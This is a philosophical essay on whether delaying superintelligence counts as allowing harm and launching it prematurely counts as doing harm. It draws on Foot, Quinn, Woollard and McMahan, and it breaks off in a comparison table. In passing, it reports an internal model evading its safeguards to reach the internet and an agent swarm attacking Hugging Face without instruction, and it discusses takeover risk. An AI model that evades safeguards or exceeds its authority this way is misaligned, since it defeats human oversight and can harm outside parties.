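# Doing and allowing harm in the decision when to empower superintelligence

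## The choice and the distinction between doing and allowing

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders and the governments that might regulate them have to decide when it should exist and when, if ever, it should hold power over human affairs. If they wait too long, people will go on dying of diseases that it might have cured. If they empower it too soon, it may kill everyone, or humans may lose control of their future. Many people feel that the second mistake is worse, because someone who launches a lethal system kills people, whereas someone who waits only lets them die. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether this difference between doing harm and allowing it matters morally. For superintelligence, the questions are whether those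 who wait too long are less to blame than those who rush, and whether the answer should affect the decision about when to empower it.

### The lives on each side

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) begins his account of the harm of waiting with the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery and models how long the patient should wait.

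The figure of 62 million is only an upper limit on the deaths of delay, meaning deaths during the wait that an earlier, successful superintelligence would have prevented. It includes all deaths worldwide at today's rate, and nobody knows what share of them a superintelligence could prevent. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation medicine would lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. He considers this assumption conservative, but in a world of some eight billion people, that risk would still mean between five and six million deaths a year.

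Nobody knows how fast the benefits would come, either. Researchers would have to test the new treatments, and factories and clinics would have to make and deliver them. If this took five years, delaying a launch from 2030 to 2031 would make no difference to people who die in 2030, because no cure would have reached them in time. The delay would instead affect people who die in 2035, when the cures would otherwise have been available. The comparison also depends on what medicine achieves in the meantime. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he says so in an essay that asks the industry to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The more lives weaker AI saves during the wait, the fewer deaths can be attributed to the wait. The number could still be large. Amodei's father died of a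 disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and a delay of any length would leave some families with the same kind of loss.

Launching superintelligence, on the other hand, could kill everyone alive, which would equal roughly 130 years of deaths at the present rate. The likelihood of this is disputed. Bostrom cites the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard it as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods or anything like them, and others who think that even a one-in-ten chance would justify an indefinite moratorium. A launch could also go badly without killing people. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, argued in an essay of 30 November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably pursues what people intend, might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding (summarized in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT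 Turns 4*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called a cure for cancer in return for all say over the future "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. People who share his view will not decide whether to launch by counting deaths alone.

### Withholding and delegating

There are four ways to withhold superintelligence:

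- never building it;
- stopping work that one has begun;
- finishing a system and then keeping it back, either unreleased or without authority to act;
- preventing other people from building or releasing it, through law or force (enforced delay).

The same person might die of the same illness in all four cases, but the withholder's relation to that death differs in each. A developer who never starts has neither offered a rescue nor taken one away. A developer who locks up a finished system already has a possible means of rescue. A government that bans the work prevents a would-be rescuer from helping people they might have saved. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to impose such a ban worldwide, covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. OpenAI's essay, by contrast, contains a conditional form of never building, since the company would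 rather not create superintelligence at all than create it in a way that gives up human control.

AI companies faced smaller versions of the choice in the autumn of 2026. In September Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman agreed on the need for a slower pace but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping. That same month, OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off the initial training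 of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses any newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Some observers thought this was far too little. On 1 December Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international deal.

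The number of deaths from such pauses is hard to estimate because it depends on how much a pause delays the arrival of superintelligence. About seven million people die worldwide every six weeks, but Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival reaches superintelligence first, a six-week pause at Anthropic may not delay its arrival at all. A pause at one company may therefore make little difference, while a ban that bound every developer could cause a longer delay.

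Empowering a system also involves more than building it. Someone who uses AI as a tool sets it a task, looks at the result and decides what to do with it. Delegating authority to AI means letting it decide or act without a person approving each step, and perhaps without anyone who could reverse the outcome. Giving a system broad power of this kind before there is good reason to trust it is premature delegation. Amodei made a similar distinction in a post of 25 November, which appears in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea", but had mixed views on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish.

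His examples show that delegation comes in degrees. A self-driving car already makes decisions that lives depend on, and in February Amodei had told *The New York Times* that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The car differs from a government of machines in how broad its authority is and how easily people can take that authority back. Using AI to build its own successors falls between the two, and Anthropic does not expect this to be safe without meaningful human supervision. An AI that designs drugs under supervision might save many of the people who would otherwise die because of delay, without a broad handover of power.

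A system can also exceed the authority people gave it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei stresses that nobody had asked them to attack those targets. Building and testing a far more capable system might be dangerous enough, even before anyone decided to delegate to it. The "launch" in arguments about timing is therefore a simplification. Bostrom concedes that the system may spread gradually through the economy, with no single moment of launch, and he treats launch as one event to make the structure of the choice clear.

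### Doing, allowing and enabling

A person does harm when the harm comes about through his own agency, as when he pushes a swimmer under the water. He allows harm when he fails to prevent harm from another source, as when he sees a stranger drowning and does not pull her out. He enables harm when he removes an obstacle or supplies a means, and someone or something else then does the harm, as when he gives his car keys to a drunk friend who runs over a cyclist.

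Philippa Foot, the British philosopher whose 1967 article on abortion began the modern debate, later gave a pair of rescue cases in "Killing and Letting Die". As philosophers now usually tell them, a driver is hurrying to save five people from drowning. In the first case, she learns that one person is drowning somewhere else, and if she turns aside to save him she will reach the five too late. In the second, one person is trapped on the only road to the five, and she can reach them in time only by driving over him. If she drives on in either case, five people live and one dies, but most people who hear the cases think she may drive on only in the first.

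The doctrine of doing and allowing would explain this reaction. It holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm, though it does not forbid all harmful action or excuse every failure to help. Under the doctrine, saving five lives justifies leaving one person to drown but not crushing one. Foot explained the difference by whether the agent starts the sequence of events that ends in the death or lets it continue. The driver who passes the drowning man lets the tide continue to drown him, whereas if she drives over the trapped man, she starts a new sequence that kills him.

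Withholding superintelligence partly resembles driving past the person in these cases, and launching it prematurely partly resembles driving over him. But Foot's driver knows who will die, whereas a developer has only a probability of catastrophe and a guess at the number of lives saved. The person the driver runs over also gains nothing from the rescue, while nearly everyone endangered by a launch might benefit from it. The driver who passes the drowning man lets him die because she is saving five others. A developer who waits has a comparable reason only if waiting makes the later launch safer.

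It can also be unclear whether an act counts as doing or allowing harm. Fiona Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* compares Foot's account with that of the American philosopher Warren Quinn. On Foot's account, a person who removes an obstacle to a harmful sequence merely allows the harm. Quinn's distinction depends on whether the person's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or a failure to act, so actively removing an obstacle seems to count as doing harm. The two accounts could therefore classify the same act differently when someone removes a safeguard and leaves an AI system to do the damage.

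They agree more readily about people who are not yet in danger. Quinn imagines a man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it goes out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. The man has allowed the death, although the neighbour was in no obvious danger when he left. Woollard concludes that the timing of the threat is irrelevant and that what counts is whether the threat is suitably independent of the agent, though she admits that this notion still needs spelling out. On this reading, a long delay can count as allowing the death of a person who is healthy today and dies of cancer before the delay ends.

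Bodily movement is also a poor guide to whether someone does harm or allows it. In an example of Foot's, an actor spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and so does harm by inaction. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett describes a benefactor who telephones to cancel a payment and lets a starving child die, and so allows harm by acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that both examples are contested, but they give some reason not to classify a pause by the orders and signatures it requires. The distinction doesn't depend on certainty either. A poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing has still killed her victim if the victim dies of it. By the same reasoning, if a developer launches a system with a small chance of disaster and it causes one, the low probability does not mean that the developer merely allowed the disaster.

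### Cause, permission and blame

Three questions about a death are easy to confuse: what caused it, whether the choice behind it was permissible, and how much blame the chooser deserves.

On a common account of causation, one event causes another if, roughly, the second would not have happened without the first. By this test, someone who forgets to water their plants causes them to die, and Foot's driver is a cause of the drowning of the man she drives past, since he would have lived if she had turned aside. So admitting that withholding superintelligence causes deaths in this broad sense does little to show that withholding it is doing harm rather than allowing it. The test can also miss a killing. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death while a colleague stands ready to do the same if the officer stays at home. The prisoner would have died anyway, yet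 the officer plainly killed him. Likewise, a developer who launches a lethal system cannot excuse itself by saying that a rival would have launched one a month later.

The doctrine of doing and allowing concerns what is permissible. Quinn defended it by arguing that people have a right not to be harmed by others and a right to others' help, and that the right against harm is much harder to override. He denied that this makes every unjustified killing worse than every unjustified letting die. He drew a comparison with the privacy of the home. The police may enter a house on grounds that would not justify a neighbour in entering, so the right against the police is easier to override. But police who break in without justification behave at least as badly as a neighbour who does the same.

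Quinn held that blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how easily a right can be overridden. How much blame a person deserves varies with what she knew, why she acted and how much control she had. Someone who lets a child drown to inherit the child's money has only allowed a death, but few would think better of him than of a motorist who kills a pedestrian without realising that anyone was there. Similarly, one AI company might withhold a finished, well-tested system to protect the profits of its older products, while patients died whom the system could have cured. Another might release a system after years of honest testing that missed a fatal flaw. The second company would have caused a catastrophe, but the first could still deserve more blame.

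Control matters here because the danger is not fixed in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and he rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice. If he is right, a developer who skipped those precautions could not blame a disaster on bad luck. The same standard applies to a developer who waits, because people who die during a pause have a stronger complaint if nobody used the time to make the launch safer.

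## The case that waiting is less culpable

Suppose a laboratory has good reason to think its system is dangerous, so it declines to build or release it and uses the pause to work on the danger. Meanwhile, people die of cancer whom the system would have saved. A rival with the same worries launches its own system, which kills a large part of humanity. Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, the laboratory that waited needs a weaker justification for the deaths it allowed than its rival needs for the deaths it caused. Permission and blame are separate questions, but they are connected because nobody deserves blame for fully justified conduct. The case that waiting is less culpable therefore begins with the reasons for believing the doctrine.

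### Aid and injury

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, divided duties into negative duties to refrain from such things as killing and robbing, and positive duties to help. She stretched the term "positive duties" to include acts of charity that nobody strictly owes.

Foot thought that when two duties of the same kind conflict, we should usually help the most people or injure the fewest. A doctor may refuse a scarce drug to one patient who needs all of it and give it to five who need a fifth each, because both options are ways of giving aid. The driver of a runaway tram should steer towards one man rather than five, because he will injure someone whichever way he goes. But Foot thought the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to aid, so helping a larger number of people does not by itself justify injuring others. Doctors therefore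 may not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if the serum would save several patients.

Foot's closest example to a dangerous launch is a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect that does nothing to help save the five. Foot still thought the case quite unlike that of the scarce drug, and she expected his relatives to win if they sued. A laboratory that launches to cure disease and kills people as a side effect is in the hospital's position, whereas one that waits has at most failed to bring aid. Foot did think there was something wrong with people in rich countries for letting others starve abroad, but she called it nonsense to pretend that only the law distinguishes this from sending them poisoned food.

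Arguments for an early launch tend to compare total benefits with total harms. In Bostrom's models, for instance, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If Foot is right, a favourable total is not enough to justify launching when launching would kill people and waiting would only fail to save them.

Some of her remarks could support the launcher, however. She did not claim that injuring one person to help others is always wrong, whatever the balance of good and evil. She also said that it may matter whether the person who suffers was uninvolved in the threatened disaster, and disease and old age already threaten everyone a launch would endanger. In another of her examples, rising water traps a party of cavers behind a man stuck in the mouth of the cave. She thought they could reasonably blow him out with dynamite if he would otherwise drown with them. A launcher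 might reason the same way about people who will die of old age anyway. But the man in the cave loses very little time, whereas a healthy child killed by a failed launch loses most of a lifetime.

### Authority over one's own body

Foot relied mainly on cases to show that the duty not to injure is stricter. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tried to explain why (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his explanation at length). He returned to the person trapped on the road, whom rescuers could run over in order to reach others in time, and asked what would follow if killing were no harder to justify than letting die. Whether the rescuers could run him over would then depend on whether the others stood to gain more than he stood to lose, and not on what he wanted. He would have no real say over his own body, which would belong to the community to use wherever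 it did most good. Quinn concluded that a person's body is his own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others.

A premature launch would override the say that almost everyone alive has over their own body. The developer would be risking the bodies of some eight billion people, most of whom it had never asked, based on its own estimate that people would gain overall. A laboratory that waits claims no such power over anyone. A patient who dies during the wait had authority over her own body, but not over the laboratory's work. Quinn's argument applies only to people who object to the danger, because having a say over one's body includes being able to accept a risk to it.

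The encyclopedia also reports an objection from Frances Howard-Snyder. She argued that Quinn may have shown that some rights must take precedence if people are to have a say over their bodies, but he did not show why these should be rights against being harmed. Giving precedence to rights over the upper half of the body would be arbitrary, she wrote, but the rationale for it seems no worse than Quinn's. A dying patient could use this objection to argue that her body is hardly her own if a company may leave it to decay while holding a cure on its servers.

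### Protection against being imposed upon

Woollard tries to close the gap in *If This Is My Body* (2013). In her main example, a snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital at once. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach the hospital too late. In a second version, the boulder blocks Bob's road, and he can get through only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor. Most people think that Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second.

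In Woollard's analysis, a person does harm if some fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm, and merely allows it if every relevant fact about his behaviour is a background condition. If Bob pushes a boulder that kills Victor, his push is part of the sequence. If Bob instead fails to block the boulder with his car, the car's absence is a background condition, like the absence of a wall. The same is true if Bob's car was already in the way and he drives it off. But if the car was Victor's, Bob does harm by moving it, because he takes away protection that belonged to Victor.

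She then argues that something belongs to a person only if they are protected against two kinds of intrusion. A car is not really its owner's if anyone may take it whenever they need it, or if the owner must hand it over whenever someone else needs it more. She calls it causal imposition when another person's behaviour damages what belongs to someone, and normative imposition when another person's needs oblige the owner to give up its use. A rule against doing harm guards against the first, and a permission to allow harm guards against the second. Without both, she argues, even a person's body would not belong to them.

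Woollard can therefore reply to the dying patient. Authority over one's body is a power to stop other people from interfering with it, and it does not extend to nature or to other people's belongings. If a sudden storm soaks someone, nobody has infringed her authority over her body, even if a bystander had a spare umbrella.

A laboratory that never builds superintelligence resembles Bob when he lets the boulder roll. One that finishes a system and locks it away is closer to a man in a case that Woollard takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. The man learns that his accountant is about to sign away a tenth of his income to save a remote village, and tells the accountant not to. The villagers die. Although the man acted, Woollard holds that he only allowed their deaths, because the money was his. She would say so even if the villagers had already lived on the interest from his account for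 a year. But a laboratory that launches a lethal system starts a sequence of events that ends in harm to its victims' bodies, provided that the system's own choices do not count as breaking the sequence.

The comparison with the village covers only what belongs to the laboratory, so it does not excuse a government that bans other people's work. Even for the laboratory's own system, ownership is a weak justification for waiting when so many lives are at stake. Woollard accepts that strong reasons can override an owner's authority. For example, a driver who sees a man have a heart attack must take him to hospital even if this seriously damages her car. The doctrine also permits people to allow harm mainly when preventing it would require a large sacrifice from them, and releasing a superintelligence might make its developer very rich. The laboratory therefore has to defend waiting by pointing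 to the danger that release poses to everyone else.

### What killing adds to a death

In *A Robust Defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, Xiaofei Liu defends the doctrine by counting the goods and evils involved in doing harm and in allowing it. A person who dies loses his life and his authority over it, whether someone killed him or let him die. Killing adds an unjust interference with that authority. Liu regards this as a separate evil because it can occur without any loss. If a neuroscientist builds a device to control someone's mind and it has no effect, he has still wronged her. Liu also argues that an agent's freedom to decide whether to help has some value, even when a stronger reason overrides it, but the freedom to interfere unjustly with others has none. So allowing a harm involves one fewer evil and one more good than doing the same harm.

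If Liu is right, people might have a complaint against a developer that risked their lives even if no catastrophe followed. But the claim is moderate. Liu holds that killing one innocent person needs more justification than letting one die, and leaves open whether it needs more than letting five die. A developer could accept this and still not know how many deaths from delay would justify a given risk of catastrophe.

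Liu finds unforeseen harm harder to classify. A laboratory assistant leaves a poisonous reagent on a table for a later experiment, and a child sneaks in and drinks it. Intuitively, the assistant has not killed the child, but he would have if he had left the reagent there on purpose, knowing what the child would do. Liu concludes that whether an act is an unjust interference can depend on the agent's intention and on whether such acts are normally harmful. A developer could compare itself to the unsuspecting assistant if its honest tests had found nothing wrong, but not if it launched despite warnings from its own staff.

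### From permission to blame

These arguments concern what is harder to justify, and a conclusion about blame requires a further step. Liu notes that people who allow harm, like people who do harm, seem to meet the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are knowledge and control. A laboratory that knows what harm its delay may allow cannot claim that it had no part in the outcome. However, Liu does see a difference in attitude. Letting someone die may show disregard for her well-being, while killing her also shows disregard for her authority over her own life.

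The withholder can add that he did not create the threat, since cancer would kill people even if no laboratory had ever existed. Jonathan Bennett thought it a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" like "I had nothing to do with it". A better argument appeals to what the victims lose. Frances Kamm (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) observes that when we let someone die, he loses only life that he would have had through our help. A cancer patient who dies during a pause loses years that the laboratory's system would have given her, while a person whom the system kills loses years that he would have had without the laboratory. Only the second person can say that the laboratory took something from him, even if the two losses are equally large.

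The bioethicists Rulli and Millum (2014), in *Rescuing the duty to rescue*, give good reason to reject the argument that waiting is less culpable because nobody can identify the people who die of delay. They think people favour identifiable victims because their need is more vivid. In 1987, for example, television coverage led to widespread outrage when Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died after Oregon's public health insurance denied him a bone marrow transplant. Rulli and Millum regard this preference as a fact about human psychology that gives no moral reason to save one person rather than another. The victims' anonymity may explain why a laboratory's staff feel little guilt during a pause, and perhaps neglecting strangers is a milder fault than turning away a child at the door, but the strangers' deaths matter just as much.

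Uncertainty is a better excuse, though both sides can use it. To show that a particular patient died because of a pause, someone would have to show that the system would have worked, that it would have cured her disease and that the cure would have reached her in time. Nobody could show this for any one patient. Over millions of patients, the doubts about individuals matter less, and the main question is whether the system would have worked at all. The launcher, for her part, did not know that her system would be lethal. If blame depends on expected harm, as Quinn thought, both the person who waits and the person who launches should be judged by the probabilities they had reason to believe.

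The withholder's motive is a stronger point in his favor. He lets some people die to protect a population that includes them. Foot imagined someone who refuses food to a beggar because researchers need bodies, and she was inclined to see this as a breach of a negative duty because the person aims at the death. The withholder's plan does not require anyone to die, and he would be glad if ordinary medicine saved every patient in the meantime. An honest launcher also means well, since she wants to cure the same people, but unlike him she pursues her aim by exposing them to a danger she has created.

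### When rescue is easy

The withholder's case is weakest when the system is finished and probably safe. On the standard view, as Rulli and Millum describe it, anyone who can prevent serious harm to someone else with little sacrifice has a duty to do so. A passer-by must wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins her clothes. The duty is unsettled beyond such cases. Many people think that a man must push his expensive sports car into the path of a train to save a child on the tracks, though this costs him far more than ruined clothes. It is also unclear how many easy rescues one person must carry out when so many people need saving.

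Woollard set limits of her own in a later book. She requires people to make substantial one-off sacrifices in emergencies that involve them personally, and to contribute regularly to meeting ongoing need, according to Blair's (2015) review, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. Disease and ageing create ongoing need, so on her view a cautious laboratory might owe patients steady help of a safer kind, such as AI systems built for a single medical task, while it withheld its most powerful system.

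In a reply to Foot's article, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considered a doctor who has a life-saving drug and gives it to nobody. She argued that the doctor wrongs every patient who needed it, because each can complain that it was available and went unused. This holds even though no single patient can say he was owed the drug, since there may not be enough for everyone. If the doctor had given it to one patient who needed it, Anscombe thought, the others would have had no complaint, even if the same dose could have saved five of them. Her argument is another reason not to rest the case for waiting on the anonymity of the victims, because everyone who needed a safe and finished system can complain when a laboratory leaves it idle.

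While a superintelligence might kill everyone, its developer has a good defence for waiting, because launching it would not be an easy rescue, however little the developer had to sacrifice. That defence weakens as evidence of safety accumulates. Once more testing would hardly reduce the danger, a developer that still withholds the system is like someone who stands on a riverbank holding a life preserver and watches a swimmer drown. The developer would still only be allowing deaths, but it would have little defence for doing so.

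### Promises and special duties

Some people owe more than easy rescue. Foot notes that a man who lets his child starve may be guilty of murder, just as if he had used poison. Firefighters must risk their lives, and doctors must offer help in medical emergencies even when they are off duty. Rulli and Millum trace these professional duties to the history of the profession, an implicit contract with society and each member's voluntary assumption of the role. The duties extend only as far as the role, so a lifeguard must do more than other people for a drowning swimmer but not for someone in a burning building.

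A laboratory that had promised cures and raised money on that promise would have only some of these grounds for a special duty. AI development has no tradition of rescue comparable to medicine's, and AI companies do not have patients as doctors do. Rulli and Millum consider even the duties of medical researchers contested. But the laboratory would have taken on its role voluntarily, and how much that role bound it would depend on what it had promised and to whom. Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years is a forecast, which does not by itself commit his company to anything. Investors who bought a share of future profits are entitled to honesty about the company's plans, but not to a cure. Patients would have a much stronger claim if they had given the laboratory donations or medical records in return for a commitment to treat them, or if hospitals had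 dropped other research because they relied on its promise.

After a firm promise of a cure, holding the system back might even count as doing harm. Blair explains that, for Woollard, an actor who fails to turn up does harm because people normally presuppose that he will. The promise could make people presuppose the cure in the same way. Blair doubts that expectations can matter this much. He argues that someone who suffocates people with a fuel-air bomb does harm even in a war where such bombs have become so common that they surprise nobody.

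Even a binding promise would not oblige the laboratory to launch a dangerous system, since putting people's lives at risk is hardly a way to keep a promise to cure them. Foot held that even the strictest duty to help carries less weight than the duty not to injure, since a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children. A special duty to patients would affect what the laboratory had to do while it waited. Rulli and Millum discuss researchers in Mali who find that a participant in their malaria study has a severe heart defect that nobody in the country can treat. If flying her abroad would cost too much, the researchers can still work for better health care in Mali. Similarly, the laboratory would have to look for safer ways to help patients and put serious effort into solving the problems that prevented a safe launch. If it did neither, it would deserve more blame than a company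 that had promised nothing.

### Wars and pandemics during the wait

Some of the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented would be other people's fault. During a pause, a government might start a war or a terrorist might release an engineered virus. Foot held that the duty not to inflict injury is stricter than the duty to stop others from inflicting it, though she called the second "a very strict duty indeed". If the two were equally strict, a tyrant could make it our duty to torture one man by threatening to torture five. For the same reason, a developer would not have to launch a dangerous system just because a hostile state threatened to do something worse.

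The attacker's guilt does not necessarily reduce the withholder's, because blaming one person more does not require blaming another less. Rulli and Millum point out that psychiatrists have a duty to warn other people about a dangerous patient's threats. If a psychiatrist says nothing and the patient kills someone, the patient's guilt does not excuse the psychiatrist's silence. Liu's account even implies that allowing a murder is worse than allowing a death from disease, because a bystander who allows a preventable murder allows an unjust interference as well as the loss of a life.

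The withholder's better excuse is that he could not foresee the disaster. He does not know which wars will break out during a pause, or whether a superintelligence would prevent them or be used as a weapon in them. He would lose that excuse if intelligence agencies warned him of a particular attack and he had a well-tested system that could stop it.

A laboratory can also have a stronger duty to protect people from a threat it helped create. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case, discussed by the philosopher Jason Hanna, in which a woman has poisoned a pot of tea. She can either warn the man who is about to drink it or save five other people from drowning. Normally she would have to save the five, but intuitively she must warn the man. Similarly, if one of a laboratory's earlier models had helped a terrorist design his virus, the laboratory would have a stronger duty to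 protect the victims than an uninvolved company would.

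## Whether stopping others from building it counts as killing

A laboratory that refuses to launch a dangerous system can say that it withheld only its own work, but a government that shuts the laboratory down prevents other people from carrying out a rescue. Patients who would gladly have accepted that rescue may die. Critics of enforced delay therefore accuse its supporters of killing people, not just letting them die.

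### The charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that any slowing of AI would result in deaths. He called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported in *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* pointed out that early investors in AI, such as Andreessen, stand to gain a great deal from it. His financial interest is a reason to check the claim, but it does not refute it.

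"Murder" is too strong a word, because a murderer normally intends to kill or seriously injure someone. A legislator who votes to halt development, like a laboratory that waits, wants nobody to die. But a careless driver can kill someone without committing murder, so we still need to ask whether the legislator kills anyone.

Readers of Bostrom's paper argued about this in an online discussion in 2026. A supporter of faster AI development asked whether someone who held a gun to a surgeon's head to stop them from saving your life would be harming you. If so, the supporter argued, a government also does harm when it forcibly stops AI companies from making medical breakthroughs. Merely choosing not to work on medicine is very different.

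An opponent replied that the disease kills the patient, and that nobody has a right to the results of scientists' work unless public money has already paid for that work. A patient can sue a factory whose chemicals gave her cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have found the cure. Even if someone had forced him to retire, the opponent thought, this would harm the scientist and not the people his discovery would have saved. Nor did the opponent think that force explained why the surgeon's case is a harm, since a surgeon who walks out in the middle of an operation also harms the patient. The opponent also objected to the word "harm" itself. A policy that harms people needs a stronger justification than one that fails to help them, so calling a ban harmful puts a heavier burden of proof on its supporters before the argument has begun.

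That complaint is fair, but it applies equally to people who call the deaths a "foregone benefit", since they lighten the burden without argument. The point about lawsuits is weaker. Courts might refuse such claims only because no patient could prove she would have been cured. Our view of the scientist's forced retirement also depends on how close he was to success. If a rival kidnapped him on the morning he was due to give a poisoned woman a finished antidote, most people would say the kidnapper had killed her.

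A surgeon at the operating table, like the scientist on that last morning, has a known patient and a proven method. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and nobody knows which diseases it would cure. The surgeon's operation also endangers nobody outside the room. The supporter of faster development conceded that the case for acceleration depended largely on low risk. Matthew Barnett (2026) defends acceleration on similar grounds in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He also accepts that AI might kill people, but wants to weigh that danger against the billions of living people AI might save or make better off.

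### Taking away someone else's net

Jeff McMahan (1993) proposed a test for cases of this kind in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*. In one of his examples, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up below. If the man's enemy drags the net away, the enemy kills him, but if the firefighter moves it to another building to catch two other people, the firefighter only lets him die, even though both have removed the net.

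McMahan's explanation, as Woollard gives it in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, depends on three facts about the protection: who provided it, whether it was already working, and whether it needed anything more from the person who provided it. Someone who removes protection merely lets the victim die if he provided it himself and it was either not yet working or still needed his help; otherwise he kills the victim. So the firefighter merely lets the victim die, because he had brought the net and it had not yet caught anyone, while the enemy kills, because he had no part in providing it.

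The enemy is malicious and the firefighter is not, so our dislike of the enemy may affect how we describe what he does. Woollard answers this objection with a case in which the motive stays the same. A man moves a net because his wife is trapped at the top of another burning building. If the net is his own, he only allows the jumper to die, but if it belongs to the jumper, he does harm. Woollard admits that many people would still call it murder if the man took away his own net just to protect its expensive frame from the heat. She thinks they are responding to a separate difference, between allowing harm by acting and allowing it by staying still. If so, a laboratory that destroyed a finished, safe system would have more to justify than one that never built it, even if both only allowed deaths.

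Under McMahan's test, most developers who withhold their own systems let people die rather than kill them, because a laboratory that stops its research or locks up a finished system withdraws its own aid before that aid has started to work. This could change once the system is released. Suppose a system had designed a drug that any factory could make. If the laboratory then destroyed every copy of the formula, it would kill the patients who depended on the drug, because it would remove protection that no longer needed its help. But if the system had to calculate a new dose for each patient every week on the laboratory's own computers, switching it off would only let them die.

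A government that bans other people's work blocks aid that it was not itself providing, so by McMahan's test it kills the patients whom that aid would have saved. However, his examples involve protection that already exists, whereas a ban mostly stops protection from being created. A ban is more like closing a factory that would have made nets next year than like dragging away a net. Foot and Quinn differ over removed obstacles, so they would disagree even about the net, though Quinn thought that some cases of withdrawn aid might need special treatment. Timothy Hall and Matthew Hanser, among others, have argued that preventing a rescue belongs in its own category.

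### Enabling and the runaway cart

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland defend such a category in their 2016 book *Responding to Global Poverty*, which Woollard discusses in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019). They imagine a cart that rolls down a hill and injures Bill. If Sue pushes the cart, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If Sue takes away a rock that would have stopped the cart, she enables harm. Her action matters to the outcome, but the process that injures Bill starts with the cart, and no complete causal process runs from her action to his injury.

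Barry and Øverland think that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. They observe that people agree about the push and the missing rock but not about the rock that Sue removes. More people say that she does harm if she knows that Bill will be badly hurt and she could easily have left the rock alone. If Barry and Øverland are right, people who think superintelligence is fairly safe will tend to call a ban killing, and people who think it is deadly will tend not to, so the label may reflect what they already believe about the danger.

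On this account, a ban on superintelligence looks like enabling, because the disease does the damage, not the government. But Woollard doubts that physical processes can settle the matter. Passing a law or sending money through a bank can be part of an unbroken sequence of events even though neither transfers energy between bodies as Sue's push does. She also denies that removing a barrier always merely enables harm. On her view, Bob does harm if he drives Victor's own car out of the boulder's path.

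A ban, though, is more like towing away a third person's car when the owner is happy to leave it where it protects Victor. Neither Victor nor the person who tows it owns the car. A patient could say that the government had taken something of hers if she had already paid for a treatment or her taxes had funded it, but not if she merely hoped for a future cure.

The table applies these accounts to the four ways of withholding. None of the philosophers wrote about superintelligence, so the entries extend their views.

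| Way of withholding | McMahan | Barry and Øverland | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never building it | Letting die | Allowing | Allowing |
| Stopping one's own work | Letting die | Allowing, or enabling if the developer destroys the work | Allowing |
| Keeping back a finished system | Letting die, unless the system already helps people without the developer | Allowing, or enabling if the developer withdraws it from use | Allowing, unless patients have a claim to it |
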